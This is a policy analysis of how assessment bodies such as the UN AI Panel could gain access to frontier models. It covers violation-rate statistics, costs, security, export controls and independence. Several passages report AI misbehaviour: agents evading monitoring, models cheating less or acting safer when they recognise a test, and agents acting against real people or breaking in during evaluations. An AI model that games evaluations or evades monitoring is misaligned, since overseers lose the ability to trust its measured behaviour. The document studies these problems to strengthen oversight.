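If the agent breaks the instruction with probability *p* on each task, the chance of seeing no violations in *n* independent tasks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. If the true rate were higher, the evaluator would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one violation. When *n* is large, the bound is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. With no violations in 300 tasks, the bound is about 1%, and with none in 3,000 it is about 0.1%.

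Whether 300 trials are enough depends on how rare the failure is. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitoring in about 2% of them. A test of 300 independent trials would almost certainly catch a failure that common. If the rate were 0.1%, the same test would miss it about three times out of four. That rate would still matter to a company running 10,000 agents, which would see about ten violations each time every agent did one task.

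The rule also assumes that the evaluator recognises every violation. If the evaluator misses half of them, a clean result from 300 trials rules out only violation rates above about 2%. Repeating the same few tasks weakens the result far more. If the 300 trials are ten tasks run 30 times each, and the agent always does the same thing on a given task, there are only ten independent observations and the upper bound on the violation rate is 26%.

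Even many independent trials can mislead if they differ from real use. If the test leaves out a kind of work that makes up 10% of customer requests, and the agent breaks the instruction in a fifth of those cases, the real violation rate is at least 2%, even if the agent passes all 3,000 trials. Running more trials of the same kind would make the evaluator more confident in an estimate that is too low.

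Usage records are the best remedy. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, describes a method in which an unreleased model replies to real conversations with identifying details removed. The test cases resemble actual use because customers wrote them. Outsiders can try something similar with public collections of conversations, but older collections may not reflect how people use AI now. To measure how well public conversations work, OpenAI had five of its models write new replies in roughly 100,000 of them and compared the rate of bad behaviour with the rate in its private data from real use. An outsider could generate and grade the replies but would not have the private data needed for the comparison.

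### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, undermines the calculation in a different way. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, warns that a model might hide dangerous abilities during a test or act safer than it is. If a model breaks instructions only when it believes the situation is real, trials in which it suspects a test can't show how it would behave in real use.

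UK AISI found that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. In Anthropic's own audits, readings of the model's internal activity linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, a narrower measure discussed in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). To illustrate how much this could matter, the table shows the upper bound after a test with no failures if the evaluator discards 43% or 96% of the trials.

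| Trials without a failure | Bound if every trial counts | Bound after discarding 43% | Bound after discarding 96% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.7% | 22% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.18% | 2.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.018% | 0.25% |

The last column is probably too pessimistic, since a model's suspicion doesn't necessarily change its behaviour. But even that column assumes that evaluators can tell which trials to discard. If a model doesn't mention its suspicion, they would need to read its internal activity. The trials they keep may also be the simpler ones, which gave the model less reason for suspicion.

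Cheema complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about how much Mythos 5.2's behaviour changes when it recognises a test, or in which direction. The direction is not obvious. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use at OpenAI, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did, and that effect reversed when the researchers named the wrong purpose.

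An experiment with Claude Fable 5.2 seems to contradict this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, compared with a fall from 57% to 53% for the previous version, Fable 5.1. But the line also hinted at what the test was measuring, which fits Hsu and Arnesen's explanation. The experiment covered a single task and took only a couple of days, so it is weak evidence about the model in general. Still, peralice needed only the access a customer gets, and an assessment body could cite a larger version of the same comparison.

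An evaluator can add a line telling a model that it is in a test, but cannot easily convince it that it is not. With white-box access, researchers can try to suppress the model's suspicion that it is being tested. They find a pattern of internal activity associated with recognising a test, weaken it while the model works, and compare the results with those from weakening random patterns. In a passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Anthropic reports that suppressing one such pattern in Claude Opus 4.6 moderately increased misaligned behaviour, while weakening random patterns had much smaller effects. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a similar result for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5.

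Weakening an internal pattern may affect more than test recognition, and other patterns may carry the same information. But this method directly tests whether recognizing a test changes the model's behavior, which ordinary trials cannot do, however many are run. The need to study test recognition is therefore the best scientific reason for giving evaluators white-box access.

Outside evaluators already do not need anyone's permission to study how open-weight models recognise tests. Many of these models come from China, and Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from showing almost no recognition that they were being tested to nearly the level of American models within a few months. Findings from open-weight models may not carry over to closed ones.

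### What it costs to use access

Computing for a simple test is affordable. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, so 3,000 trials in which the agent writes 100,000 tokens each would cost $12,000. At a million tokens per trial, they would cost $120,000. Charges for the text the agent reads could double these amounts. To reach a 0.1% bound after discarding 96% of the trials, an evaluator would need to run about 75,000 trials, which would cost $300,000 to $3 million for output alone.

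Checking the results can cost more than producing them. METR used about $400,000 of credits to read some 1,300 transcripts at OpenAI with the help of models, or roughly $300 per transcript. At that price, reading 3,000 transcripts would cost over $900,000. But METR was asking open questions about very long records. A program could check much more cheaply whether an agent had changed a forbidden file.

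People are harder to find than computing time. If five people test each new model for 20 business days, each model takes 100 person-days. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* mentions research on more than 30 frontier systems in two years, or about 15 a year. An assessment body that tested as many would need 1,500 person-days a year, or roughly seven full-time testers. It would also need engineers to build the tests and keep the computers secure, and specialists in models' internals for white-box work.

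Tests can also go wrong. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after agents in one of its cyber tests acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI tightened internet controls and added live monitoring, which took several of its teams and help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. On 1 October, about two months after reporting the incident, AISI announced that it could resume most testing. A small international body that had to stop testing for two months might miss the deadline for its next report.

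Neither assessment body has its own testers, so both would have to rely on an evaluator for anything at AL1 or above. Either could still read a developer's internal risk report or ask for a statement about a draft finding.

Members' own research groups could run tests through the public interface and publish them under their own names. For example, a group could test a model's safeguards with 300 questions in each of 50 languages. The 15,000 answers would cost about $300 if they averaged 500 tokens each. Speakers of those languages would need about 500 hours to check them, at two minutes per answer. The UN Panel, with members from nearly 40 countries, is better placed than most evaluators to find those speakers.

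## Keeping shared access secure

An evaluator who tests a model through the public interface learns nothing that a paying customer could not, but deeper access gives outsiders material that they could leak or thieves could steal. Most members of both assessment bodies work part-time from their own institutions, in dozens of countries, some of which are rivals. This makes them harder to protect than a single evaluator with one office and one employer.

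### What could be lost

The most serious loss would be a model's weights. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters, and the developer cannot take the copy back. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA, which Meta distributed to approved outside researchers in February 2023. The full model, weights included, ended up on a public file-sharing network.

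Trade secrets can more easily leak without anyone noticing. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several developers might unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Even the probabilities a model gives to possible next words can reveal details of its size and design.

An unreleased model may also have abilities that the public version lacks or refuses to use. For example, a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only version to assist with a cyberattack. Users could lose their privacy if outsiders saw their conversations, and removing names does not always hide who wrote a message.

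Some findings are dangerous in themselves. A list of requests that get past a model's safeguards is as useful to a criminal as to a safety researcher. Evaluators produce such findings, so their notes need as much protection as the developer's files. Hurel and colleagues recommend rules for how evaluators store transcripts and a deadline, set in hours, for telling the developer about a dangerous capability.

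### The RUSI study

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published the study by Hurel and colleagues in May 2026. The researchers held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists and staff of frontier developers. They assessed eight kinds of access against eight risks, rating most of the combinations high, medium or low. The table shows six kinds of access and six risks.

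| Access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access never revoked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | – | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading internals, including weights | High | – | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Altering internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Training data | – | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
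| Test data and results | – | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

A high rating means the harm would be much harder to cause without that kind of access. It does not measure how likely the harm is or how much damage it would do. Test results and weights both rate high for accidental exposure, but a leaked test report would usually do far less damage than leaked weights.

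Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to alter a model's internals the riskiest kind of access. Someone with this access can weaken the model's safeguards or hide harmful behaviour in it, which affects everyone who uses the altered model afterwards, whereas tricking a model into ignoring its safety training affects only one session.

For evaluators, this danger depends on which copy of the model they alter. If they retrain a separate copy that the developer later deletes, the changes can't reach customers. Hurel and colleagues therefore recommend retraining models in an isolated environment. The copy would still be dangerous if it escaped with its safeguards removed.

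Charnock and colleagues place fine-tuning, which alters the model, in their middle access level, AL2, and reading all of a model's internal activity in AL3. Yet a developer might reasonably be more willing to let outsiders read that activity than retrain the model. The levels are therefore a better guide to how much an evaluator can learn than to the security risk.

Stolen credentials and access that nobody revokes make every other risk worse, according to the study. In August 2025, Google reported that thieves had stolen the digital tokens that connected a chatbot to companies' Salesforce accounts and used them to take large volumes of customer data. They did not need to break into Salesforce itself because the chatbot, a trusted outside product, already had access. An evaluator's account could give a thief a similar way into an AI developer's systems. If the account stays open after the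 evaluator's work ends, there may be nobody watching it.

The evidence for these dangers comes mostly from settings other than model evaluation. The study's example of access that was never revoked is a contractor's folder that anyone could open, which it calls a misconfiguration. The LLaMA case is the closest to outside evaluation, but Meta had given out the weights, which evaluators of closed models rarely need.

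The study is more useful as a checklist than as a measurement of risk. Its ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, and they are not always consistent with the study's own summary. The summary ranks queries and test records lowest for overall risk, but each has one high rating, while access to a system's settings, one of the rows omitted above, has none. The study also has no row for customers' usage data, which an assessment body would need to study misuse. Google supported the study, and both developers and evaluators took part, so it reflects the concerns of people already involved in such arrangements.

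### Forty members in their own offices

The study does not cover access by regulators or discuss an international panel, but its warning about credentials would apply strongly to the UN Panel, because each extra account gives thieves another target. Suppose each account had a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the others. Thieves would have about a 4% chance of getting into at least one of four accounts, but about a 33% chance with 40 accounts. The 1% is only illustrative, but adding people increases the risk even if every member is careful.

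Members also use laptops and networks that their universities or employers manage. A developer can require multifactor login, but it cannot easily check whether a university has updated its software or who else can use a machine. Hurel and colleagues make developers responsible for the technical controls, but expect evaluators to help screen and train people and close old accounts. The UN Panel's small secretariat would need a security officer before it could do its part. The members' three-year terms began together, so if access lasted for a whole term, the secretariat would have to close up to 40 accounts at about the same time.

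The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists two members from the United States, two from China, and others from Russia, Iran and Israel. Members' employers include Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, the Russian bank Sberbank and Zhejiang Lab in China. A developer could therefore worry about rival companies as well as rival states. OpenAI, for example, might be as reluctant to show its training records to an employee of Google DeepMind as to an employee of a Chinese laboratory.

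None of this is evidence that any member would misuse access. But governments can pressure unwilling members, and spies can break into a member's computer without the member knowing. Precautions should therefore depend on the material and on how members would handle it, not only on how much a developer trusts a particular person.

The Safety Report's organisers have an easier starting point because most of its secretariat works at the UK AI Security Institute, which already handles unreleased models. But the report's writers are also spread across institutions, so giving them all access would create many of the same problems.

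### Export controls

The most relevant export rules are those of the United States, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. BIS's *What is a deemed export?* explains that showing controlled technology to a foreign person, even inside the United States, counts as an export to that person's country. US citizens, permanent residents and people with certain protected statuses are exempt.

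For everyone else, the rule under the BIS regulations depends on the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The company needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same technology to that country, according to BIS licensing guidelines. The UN lists 38 of the Panel's 40 members under a nationality other than American. At least five of them work at American universities, and any who are US permanent residents would be exempt. A developer therefore cannot tell from the membership list alone which members it would need a licence for.

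A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removed the export category for AI model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The category dated from January 2025, and the government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. The new controls cover chips and the data centres that use them. BIS (2026) says they are meant to stop customers from using remote computing to get round existing restrictions. An assessment body that read test reports or sent a model a few thousand questions would use far less computing than the large-scale use the rule targets. A developer would still have to check whether a particular document contained technology controlled under another category.

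Access can be lost even when there is no standing rule on models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States, and treated remote use of a model as an export. GovCon Wire reported that Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so the company switched both models off for everyone.

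The order's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown, a law firm, points to three earlier opinions in which BIS said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that it may not have had that power already. One of Anthropic's customers sued. But Anthropic obeyed the order while the legal questions remained open, and other developers would probably do the same.

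On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had relaxed the controls, and the company restored Fable 5 worldwide. The UN Panel released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. If the Panel had been relying on either model to check its findings, it would have lost access for most of the last three weeks before publication.

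An organisation cannot avoid such an order by giving accounts only to its American staff. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, warns that the order can also cover foreign employees, contractors and affiliates who use a model indirectly, for example through an internal tool. The best protection for an assessment body would be an exemption, agreed in advance, for named people and a defined task. The US government could still refuse or withdraw it, so the body should also save each test's results and settings as it goes.

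### Vetting and legal status

The UN General Assembly requires Panel members to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and to keep those disclosures up to date. These disclosures can show who pays a member, but not whether the member stores files safely or is exposed to pressure from a government. The resolution does not provide for security vetting, and the Assembly did not choose the members for their ability to pass it.

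Governments normally clear people for their own secrets, and one government may not accept another's clearance. A developer could check panel members itself before giving them access, but it would then influence which scientists see the evidence. It might be better to leave the most sensitive material to an evaluator whose staff have already passed a developer's checks.

Panel members probably also have legal protections that ordinary evaluators lack. The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations protects "experts on missions", people who work for the UN without being its employees. Their papers are inviolable, and they have immunity from legal proceedings over what they say, write or do in the course of their mission. The resolution on the Panel does not mention this status, but in 1989 the International Court of Justice advised that it applied to a Romanian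 human rights expert who was serving a UN body in a personal capacity, even in relation to his own country.

This protection would give a member grounds to refuse a government's demand for confidential files, though it would not stop hackers or informal pressure. Charnock and colleagues list non-disclosure agreements among the standard safeguards, but the protection might prevent a developer from enforcing one against a member who quoted a secret document in a draft report. The protection would not cover selling the document to a competitor, because that is not part of a member's mission. The Secretary-General can waive immunity when it would obstruct justice and a waiver would not harm the UN's interests, but a developer could not count on that beforehand.

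A developer might therefore prefer to sign an agreement with an evaluator. The Safety Report's writers do not work for the UN in that role, so ordinary contracts could bind them. Neither arrangement would exempt the developer from export law.

### What the safeguards cost the science

Developers can protect shared material in several ways, and each limits what outsiders can find out.

**Panel members can work on the developer's premises**, using the company's computers under supervision and leaving with only their approved notes. Charnock and colleagues mention escorts and staff screening, which other industries already use. But visits are short, and new questions often arise after the visitors leave. METR's investigators at OpenAI, for example, needed a third visit to correct their understanding of the attack on Hugging Face. Panel members with full-time jobs on other continents would find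 repeated visits difficult, and some might not get a visa. The developer also has to provide staff to supervise visits.

**A remote interface** lets evaluators run some grey-box and white-box analyses while the weights stay on the developer's servers. They can work from home and repeat a test, so this method limits the science less than a short visit does. However, they can run only the analyses that the interface supports, and the developer's engineers may have to add a function before evaluators can use a new method. The developer could also see the questions and might train a later model to answer them well. Evaluators could keep some questions back for a final test, or use software that hides each side's secrets from the other. Charnock and colleagues say such software is not yet efficient enough for very large computations, and one version needs all parties to be online at once.

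Members could read internal risk reports or test records in a reading room, without taking copies. This would suit an assessment body that has no laboratory, and it would work well for a hundred-page report but badly for large collections of raw records. METR's investigators relied on an AI model to read most of OpenAI's transcripts, and they would have had to settle for a small sample in a room where visitors could not use software. Authors who work from notes are also more likely to misquote a document or miss a qualification, so the developer should let them check their final wording against the original.

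**A small cleared team.** A team of four would reduce the number of accounts and make vetting practical, but it would have less expertise than the full Panel. Four machine learning specialists might overlook a problem that a doctor or a Swahili speaker would notice. The other 36 members would have to accept conclusions they could not check, and choosing the team would raise questions of fairness between countries. The team could reduce the loss of expertise and checking by writing a summary for the whole Panel that omits the most sensitive details.

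**Time-limited credentials and logs.** Accounts that expire automatically are the best safeguard against access that nobody revokes, and a log of what each user opened can help trace a leak. These measures barely interfere with the research while it is under way. But if a reader later finds a mistake, the evaluators may be unable to repeat the test. Charnock and colleagues stress that independent replication needs lasting access to the same model, even after newer versions replace it. The developer could close the accounts on time but keep the model and the records, and reopen access if someone reports an error. Logs also show a developer which files worried the evaluators, so an outside custodian might need to hold the logs when the company's own conduct is under investigation.

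These safeguards work best in combination. For a confidential risk report, a reading room and two or three named readers would probably be enough. An evaluator studying a model's internal activity would need a remote interface, expiring credentials and logs, but not a copy of the weights.

### Whether any sharing is too risky

A developer could object that no safeguard is perfect and that the harm from one leak could outweigh the benefit of a better report. Hurel and colleagues agree that every kind of access carries some risk. The objection is convincing for model weights, because a leak would be permanent and would expose all of a model's abilities at once. Neither assessment body needs its members to hold a copy of the weights to answer its questions.

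The security argument against sharing is much less convincing for a redacted test record. Suppose a record states that a model broke an instruction in six of 300 trials and describes the tools and safeguards in use, but leaves out the prompts that caused the failures. If a panel member lost it, the developer would be embarrassed and a competitor might learn something about the model, but nobody could use the record to rebuild the model or repeat the failures directly. A report author could still use it to check whether the company's public summary was fair.

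Redaction has to be careful, because test results can show attackers where a model is weak. Hurel and colleagues rate this risk as medium for test data. A developer could reduce the risk by fixing the weakness before showing anyone the record. A delay of a few months would be unacceptable to an evaluator helping to decide whether to release a model, but it would matter less for a body that reports once a year, provided the report gave the date of the test.

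Raw transcripts and customers' conversations are harder to share safely. They may contain private information or dangerous instructions that a reviewer misses among millions of words, and heavy redaction could remove useful evidence. An evaluator could instead analyse the material on the developer's systems and send counts, a description of the method and a few approved extracts to the assessment body. METR's public report on the Hugging Face breach took roughly this form.

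## Independence and equal treatment of countries and companies

An evaluator can protect a developer's secrets by sending an assessment body only counts and approved extracts. But if the developer approves the extracts, it gains some control over a report about itself. An assessment body without access also depends on the developer, because it can use only what the developer publishes.

Even unfounded suspicion of bias can do damage. According to the InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, which covers expert panels convened by a network of science academies, allegations of a conflict can undermine a report no matter how competent its authors are.

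### How access can bias a report

A developer that chooses what to show outsiders can mislead them without falsifying anything or even meaning to, as METR's investigators found with OpenAI's first set of transcripts. Part-time panel members would find this harder to notice because they would not know what other records the company kept. They should ask for a list of the records before requesting any of them.

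A developer can also withdraw access after criticism, and authors may soften their wording even if nobody threatens this. METR's admission about its drafting at OpenAI is evidence of such a worry, but not of an actual withdrawal. For an assessment body, the pressure would grow with each edition. Suppose the Safety Report published a figure from one company's incident logs three years in a row. If the company then stopped sharing the logs, the writers would lose the trend as well as the new figure, so they would have more reason to soften criticism in the third year than in the first.

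Confidentiality terms can make a report misleading even if every sentence in it is true. A developer might let authors describe a reassuring test but not an alarming one from the same file. The authors would know that readers were getting the wrong impression, but could not explain why. They should leave out the reassuring test too, unless the terms let them mention that contrary evidence exists.

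Companies often want to read a draft before publication, and they do catch mistakes, but their critics usually don't see the same draft. If a company asks for 30 small changes and the panel accepts the 10 that seem harmless, the report may become noticeably milder even though no single change is wrong.

Authors can also come to rely on sources that readers cannot check, as pesticide reviewers do when they use manufacturers' unpublished studies. Mistakes then last longer, because only the few people who have read those sources can find them.

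### How the lack of access biases a report

An assessment body that uses only public evidence avoids most of these pressures, but companies still decide much of what it sees. At the July press conference on the UN Panel's report, Maria Ressa said that everyone except the developers "gets what they choose to share", according to the UN's automatic transcript. She called for "independent measurement access" for official statisticians and evaluators, with protection for users' privacy. Her proposal did not include access for the Panel itself.

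To compare the two biases, suppose a developer runs 20 equally important tests of whether a new agent follows instructions, and the agent fails five. The developer publishes eight of the results and would show 12 to an assessment body.

| What the assessment body sees | Tests | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published results only | 8 | 1 | 13% |
| Internal results that the company selects | 12 | 2 | 17% |
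| Internal results that the body selects at random | 12 | 3 on average | 25% on average |
| All results | 20 | 5 | 25% |

The company's selection brings the figure closer to the truth, but the new figure could still mislead people more. Readers know to be cautious when they see 13% beside the developer's name, but they may be less cautious about 17% from a UN body that has examined internal records.

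With a random selection, the body would still find two failures or fewer about 30% of the time, and none about 0.4% of the time. But it could calculate and publish these risks, whereas nobody can calculate the error in a sample that the developer chose. The method depends on a complete list of the 20 tests. A developer could leave its worst result off the list, but it would have to lie to do so, which is riskier than selecting favourable results.

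Access to a developer's records is clearly better than no access when the assessment body can choose which records it sees. When the developer chooses them, access is somewhat better than none if readers know that the developer chose, and not clearly better if they don't.

### The dispute over the UN Panel's topics

Critics have questioned the UN Panel's independence even though it works mainly from published research. In July 2026, Tucker and colleagues asked why the Panel emphasised frontier AI and catastrophic risk over the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause. They noted that this emphasis matched the research interests of some of the Panel's most prominent members. Without doubting these members' integrity, they objected that the Panel had not explained how it chose and ranked its topics, so readers could not tell whether the ranking reflected the topics' importance or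 the Panel's membership.

The complaint that the selection of topics is unexplained is stronger than the one about emphasis. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* covers seven domains, including health and education, the economy, human rights and child safety. Its executive summary discusses child sexual abuse material and deepfakes before catastrophic outcomes. But the report gives no method for selecting topics and says only that the Panel focused on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks.

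The Panel also listed the environment, child safety and governance instruments as possible subjects for thematic briefs, but published its first brief on loss of control. Tucker and colleagues questioned that choice too in October. The Panel had left room for urgent issues, however, and may have been responding to the Hugging Face breach, which happened after the July report. Access to developers' records would give the Panel more to write about cyberattacks by AI agents but little more about schools or water use, so it could shift the Panel's agenda further towards frontier models.

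Critics also find possible bias in the Panel's wording. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the Panel tried to be neutral by defining AI without mentioning the people who develop it, and so obscured their responsibility. But Salvaggio also quotes a passage in which the Panel identifies design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm. The wording is documented, but it does not show that a company influenced the Panel, since a committee of 40 could produce bland language without such influence.

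### Funders and conflicts of interest

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI names four donors of money or in-kind help: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund. Tucker and colleagues object that the July report gives no amounts or conditions and does not separate money from other help. They say the private donor's wealth comes from the technology sector, but write that the missing details are "not evidence of capture". They recommend pooling contributions so that no donor pays for a particular piece of work.

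The critics also have connections, which they and their publisher disclosed. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel. Tech Policy Press, which published the critique, has received money from the Omidyar Network, which also helps to fund the body being criticised. A funding link alone is therefore not enough to predict what an organisation will publish.

In September, Ahmed (2026) wrote in the news outlet Byline Times that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. A conflict of interest gives someone a possible reason to favour a company, which is enough to justify disclosure and sometimes recusal. Inferring that the conflict changed the Panel's findings would require evidence from the drafting, such as a conclusion that authors weakened after a donor intervened.

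The Panel's published rules mainly cover instructions and disclosure. Its members serve as UN experts on mission and have promised not to seek or accept instructions about their duties from any government or other source. The United Nations says that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the Panel's findings need no UN approval. The three people who help with editing and drafting answer to the Panel on content and to the United Nations University on administration.

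A member can keep this promise and still own shares or hold a research grant whose value depends on a developer. Kahl (2026) writes in *One Expert, Many Seats* that the UN assessed candidates' interests before nominating them and agreed on recusal or other measures where necessary. Tucker and colleagues object that the July report contained no individual declarations. Both can be right, because officials can assess declarations without publishing them, but outsiders then cannot judge whether the measures were adequate.

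The Panel is not fully independent of governments either. Oweke writes that member states did not want to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, yet that office coordinates it. The UN says that the Panel chooses the subjects of its briefs, but the Panel has also said it is ready "to take on new tasks as set by Member States". Governments could use that offer to request useful work, or to leave the Panel too little time for a subject they don't want it to study.

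### Members who work for AI companies

The United Nations lists employees of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Sberbank, as well as Salesforce's chief scientist, as Panel members, but nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* would have kept people with direct ties to industry or government off the main expert committee, but suggested admitting up to three experts with industry ties to each working group.

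The European Union has a stricter standard for the scientific panel that supports its AI Act. A recital in the panel's rules, printed in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025), says that its experts should be independent from any provider of AI models or systems. This standard would exclude at least the employees of Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft from the UN Panel. It suits the EU panel's work because that panel can alert regulators to dangerous models, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. But the UN Panel would also need stricter rules if its members began to read developers' confidential records.

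A panel member's employer does not necessarily explain that member's opinion. New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026) quotes Joëlle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive on the Panel, as saying that "investing in fear is not that helpful" in response to a question about warnings from former employees of AI companies, including Google DeepMind. The company's interests may have influenced the remark, but that is a guess. Ressa, a journalist, made a similar criticism at the same event, objecting to the habit of treating AI risk as either the end of the world or nothing much.

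### When only some developers grant access

Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, according to the UN Panel, compared with 35 in China and 13 in the rest of the world. The United States and China together accounted for 88% of the total. Not all of these were frontier models, but the Panel also says that American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. If developers in only one of the two countries granted access, any comparison between the countries would be unreliable.

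Unequal access could bias comparisons in either direction. Suppose American developers opened their incident logs and Chinese developers did not. American models would look more dangerous in a table of known incidents and safer in a table of safety claims confirmed by outsiders, even if there were no difference between the models.

The same problem arises between companies in one country. Anthropic found one of the four known break-ins by its models only because METR asked for transcripts. A company that never searched its records could truthfully say it knew of none. If an assessment body published the two counts side by side, the company that searched would look worse for having done so.

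Open-weight models add another imbalance, because outsiders can study the internals of many Chinese models but not those of closed American ones. An assessment body should therefore compare models only on tests that evaluators ran on all of them under the same conditions. It could still describe what it found in one company's records, but in a separate passage that does not rank that company against others.

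### When only some members can see the evidence

The UN Panel has members of 37 nationalities, and the UN presents it as a way to give all governments the same information at the same time. Evidence that only cleared members could read would work against that aim. If members were vetted by nationality, Chinese, Russian and Iranian members might be among the first to be excluded, and their governments could then dismiss a finding as the opinion of a Western subgroup.

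The split would also affect how the Panel reaches agreement. Members affirmed their "broad" agreement with the July report without having to endorse every point. Members who had not read a confidential file would have to trust those who had, or withhold support without being able to give a scientific reason.

Choosing one reader from each of the UN's five regional groups would not solve this problem, though it would look fairer. The Panel would do better to base its main conclusions only on material that all 40 members could read, even if a developer had to redact it first. The Panel would lose some sensitive evidence but keep its ability to disagree openly, which matters more for a body meant to represent every region.

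The Safety Report does not make the same promise to represent every region, but it could create a similar inequality between governments. The UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety expert advisory panel members*, an early list, includes France's national coordinator for AI and the head of Israel's national AI infrastructure plan. If advisers like these received a draft with restricted findings, their governments might learn about a model months before others did. The writers could avoid this by leaving restricted findings out of the draft until every nominating country could see them.

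### Testing the remedies

**Published access terms** would let readers judge how a developer might have influenced a finding. The terms should specify who chooses the records, which subjects are off limits, who can redact the text and how either side can end the arrangement. Both sides should publish them before the work begins, so that they cannot adjust them to suit the results. Even published terms could be unfair. For example, a company could openly offer a useless selection of files, and the assessment body would have to be willing to refuse it.

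A ban on company vetoes would protect the authors' control over their findings, but a company's right to redact can have much the same effect as a veto. If a company removes the evidence for an unwelcome conclusion, the authors may feel unable to publish that conclusion. The terms should let them publish it anyway, with a note that the company removed supporting material. The company could have ten working days to point out factual errors, and the assessment body could publish the company's comments and the authors' replies. An outsider acceptable to both sides could settle disputes over what counts as a secret.

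**Recusal** is simple for current employees. A member who works for Google DeepMind should not assess confidential records from Google or a competitor. If all five members from the companies listed above recused themselves from reviewing any developer's records, 35 would remain. Past employment, shares and research funding are harder to judge. For example, Jian Wang founded Alibaba's cloud business but now directs Zhejiang Lab, a research institute, so a rule that covered only current employers would miss his connection to Alibaba.

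Conflicts of interest can also involve evaluators. Kahl reports that a programme of the UK AI Security Institute awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, for a project he leads. Bengio sits on the programme's advisory board, which according to the UK government has no role in choosing grants. Kahl does not allege wrongdoing. But if the institute tested a model for a Safety Report that Bengio chaired, someone other than Bengio should decide how much weight to give the result.

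Outsiders can check recusals only if they know the members' interests. According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency publishes individual declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential and has a standing committee review them. Confidential review may be enough when readers can check the scientific argument themselves. When the evidence is restricted, readers have to rely more on the people who saw it, which strengthens the case for publishing those people's interests. The UN Panel should also have a separate committee decide individual conflict-of-interest cases. Oweke notes that the co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must write the Panel's procedures. They should not rule on their own conflicts.

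Sending developers the same requests would stop an assessment body from approaching only the companies it expected to cooperate. The body could set a public threshold, such as a score on a widely used benchmark, and send every developer above it the same questions and deadline. But a company that releases its weights may have little usage data, and a small developer may lack the staff to prepare files. The body should therefore ask for the same information but accept different ways of providing it.

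A public record of refusals would show whether the authors or the companies were responsible for gaps in the evidence. It should include what the body requested, what it received and any reason the company gave. A list of only the names of companies that refused would be unfair to a company that export law had prevented from answering, and would leave out one that had sent a few useless pages. A refusal should change the wording of a finding from "there is no sign of this problem" to "the company did not let outsiders look for this problem", though it is not evidence that the model is dangerous. The UN Panel could publish such a record without recommending any policy.

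Labels on restricted evidence must appear in the summary, because many officials will read nothing else. A symbol that sends readers to an appendix would be too easy to miss. A labeled finding could read, "In records that the developer selected and five Panel members examined, the agent failed two of 12 tests." If nearly every important finding needed such a label, readers would have good reason to question whether the report was still a public scientific assessment.

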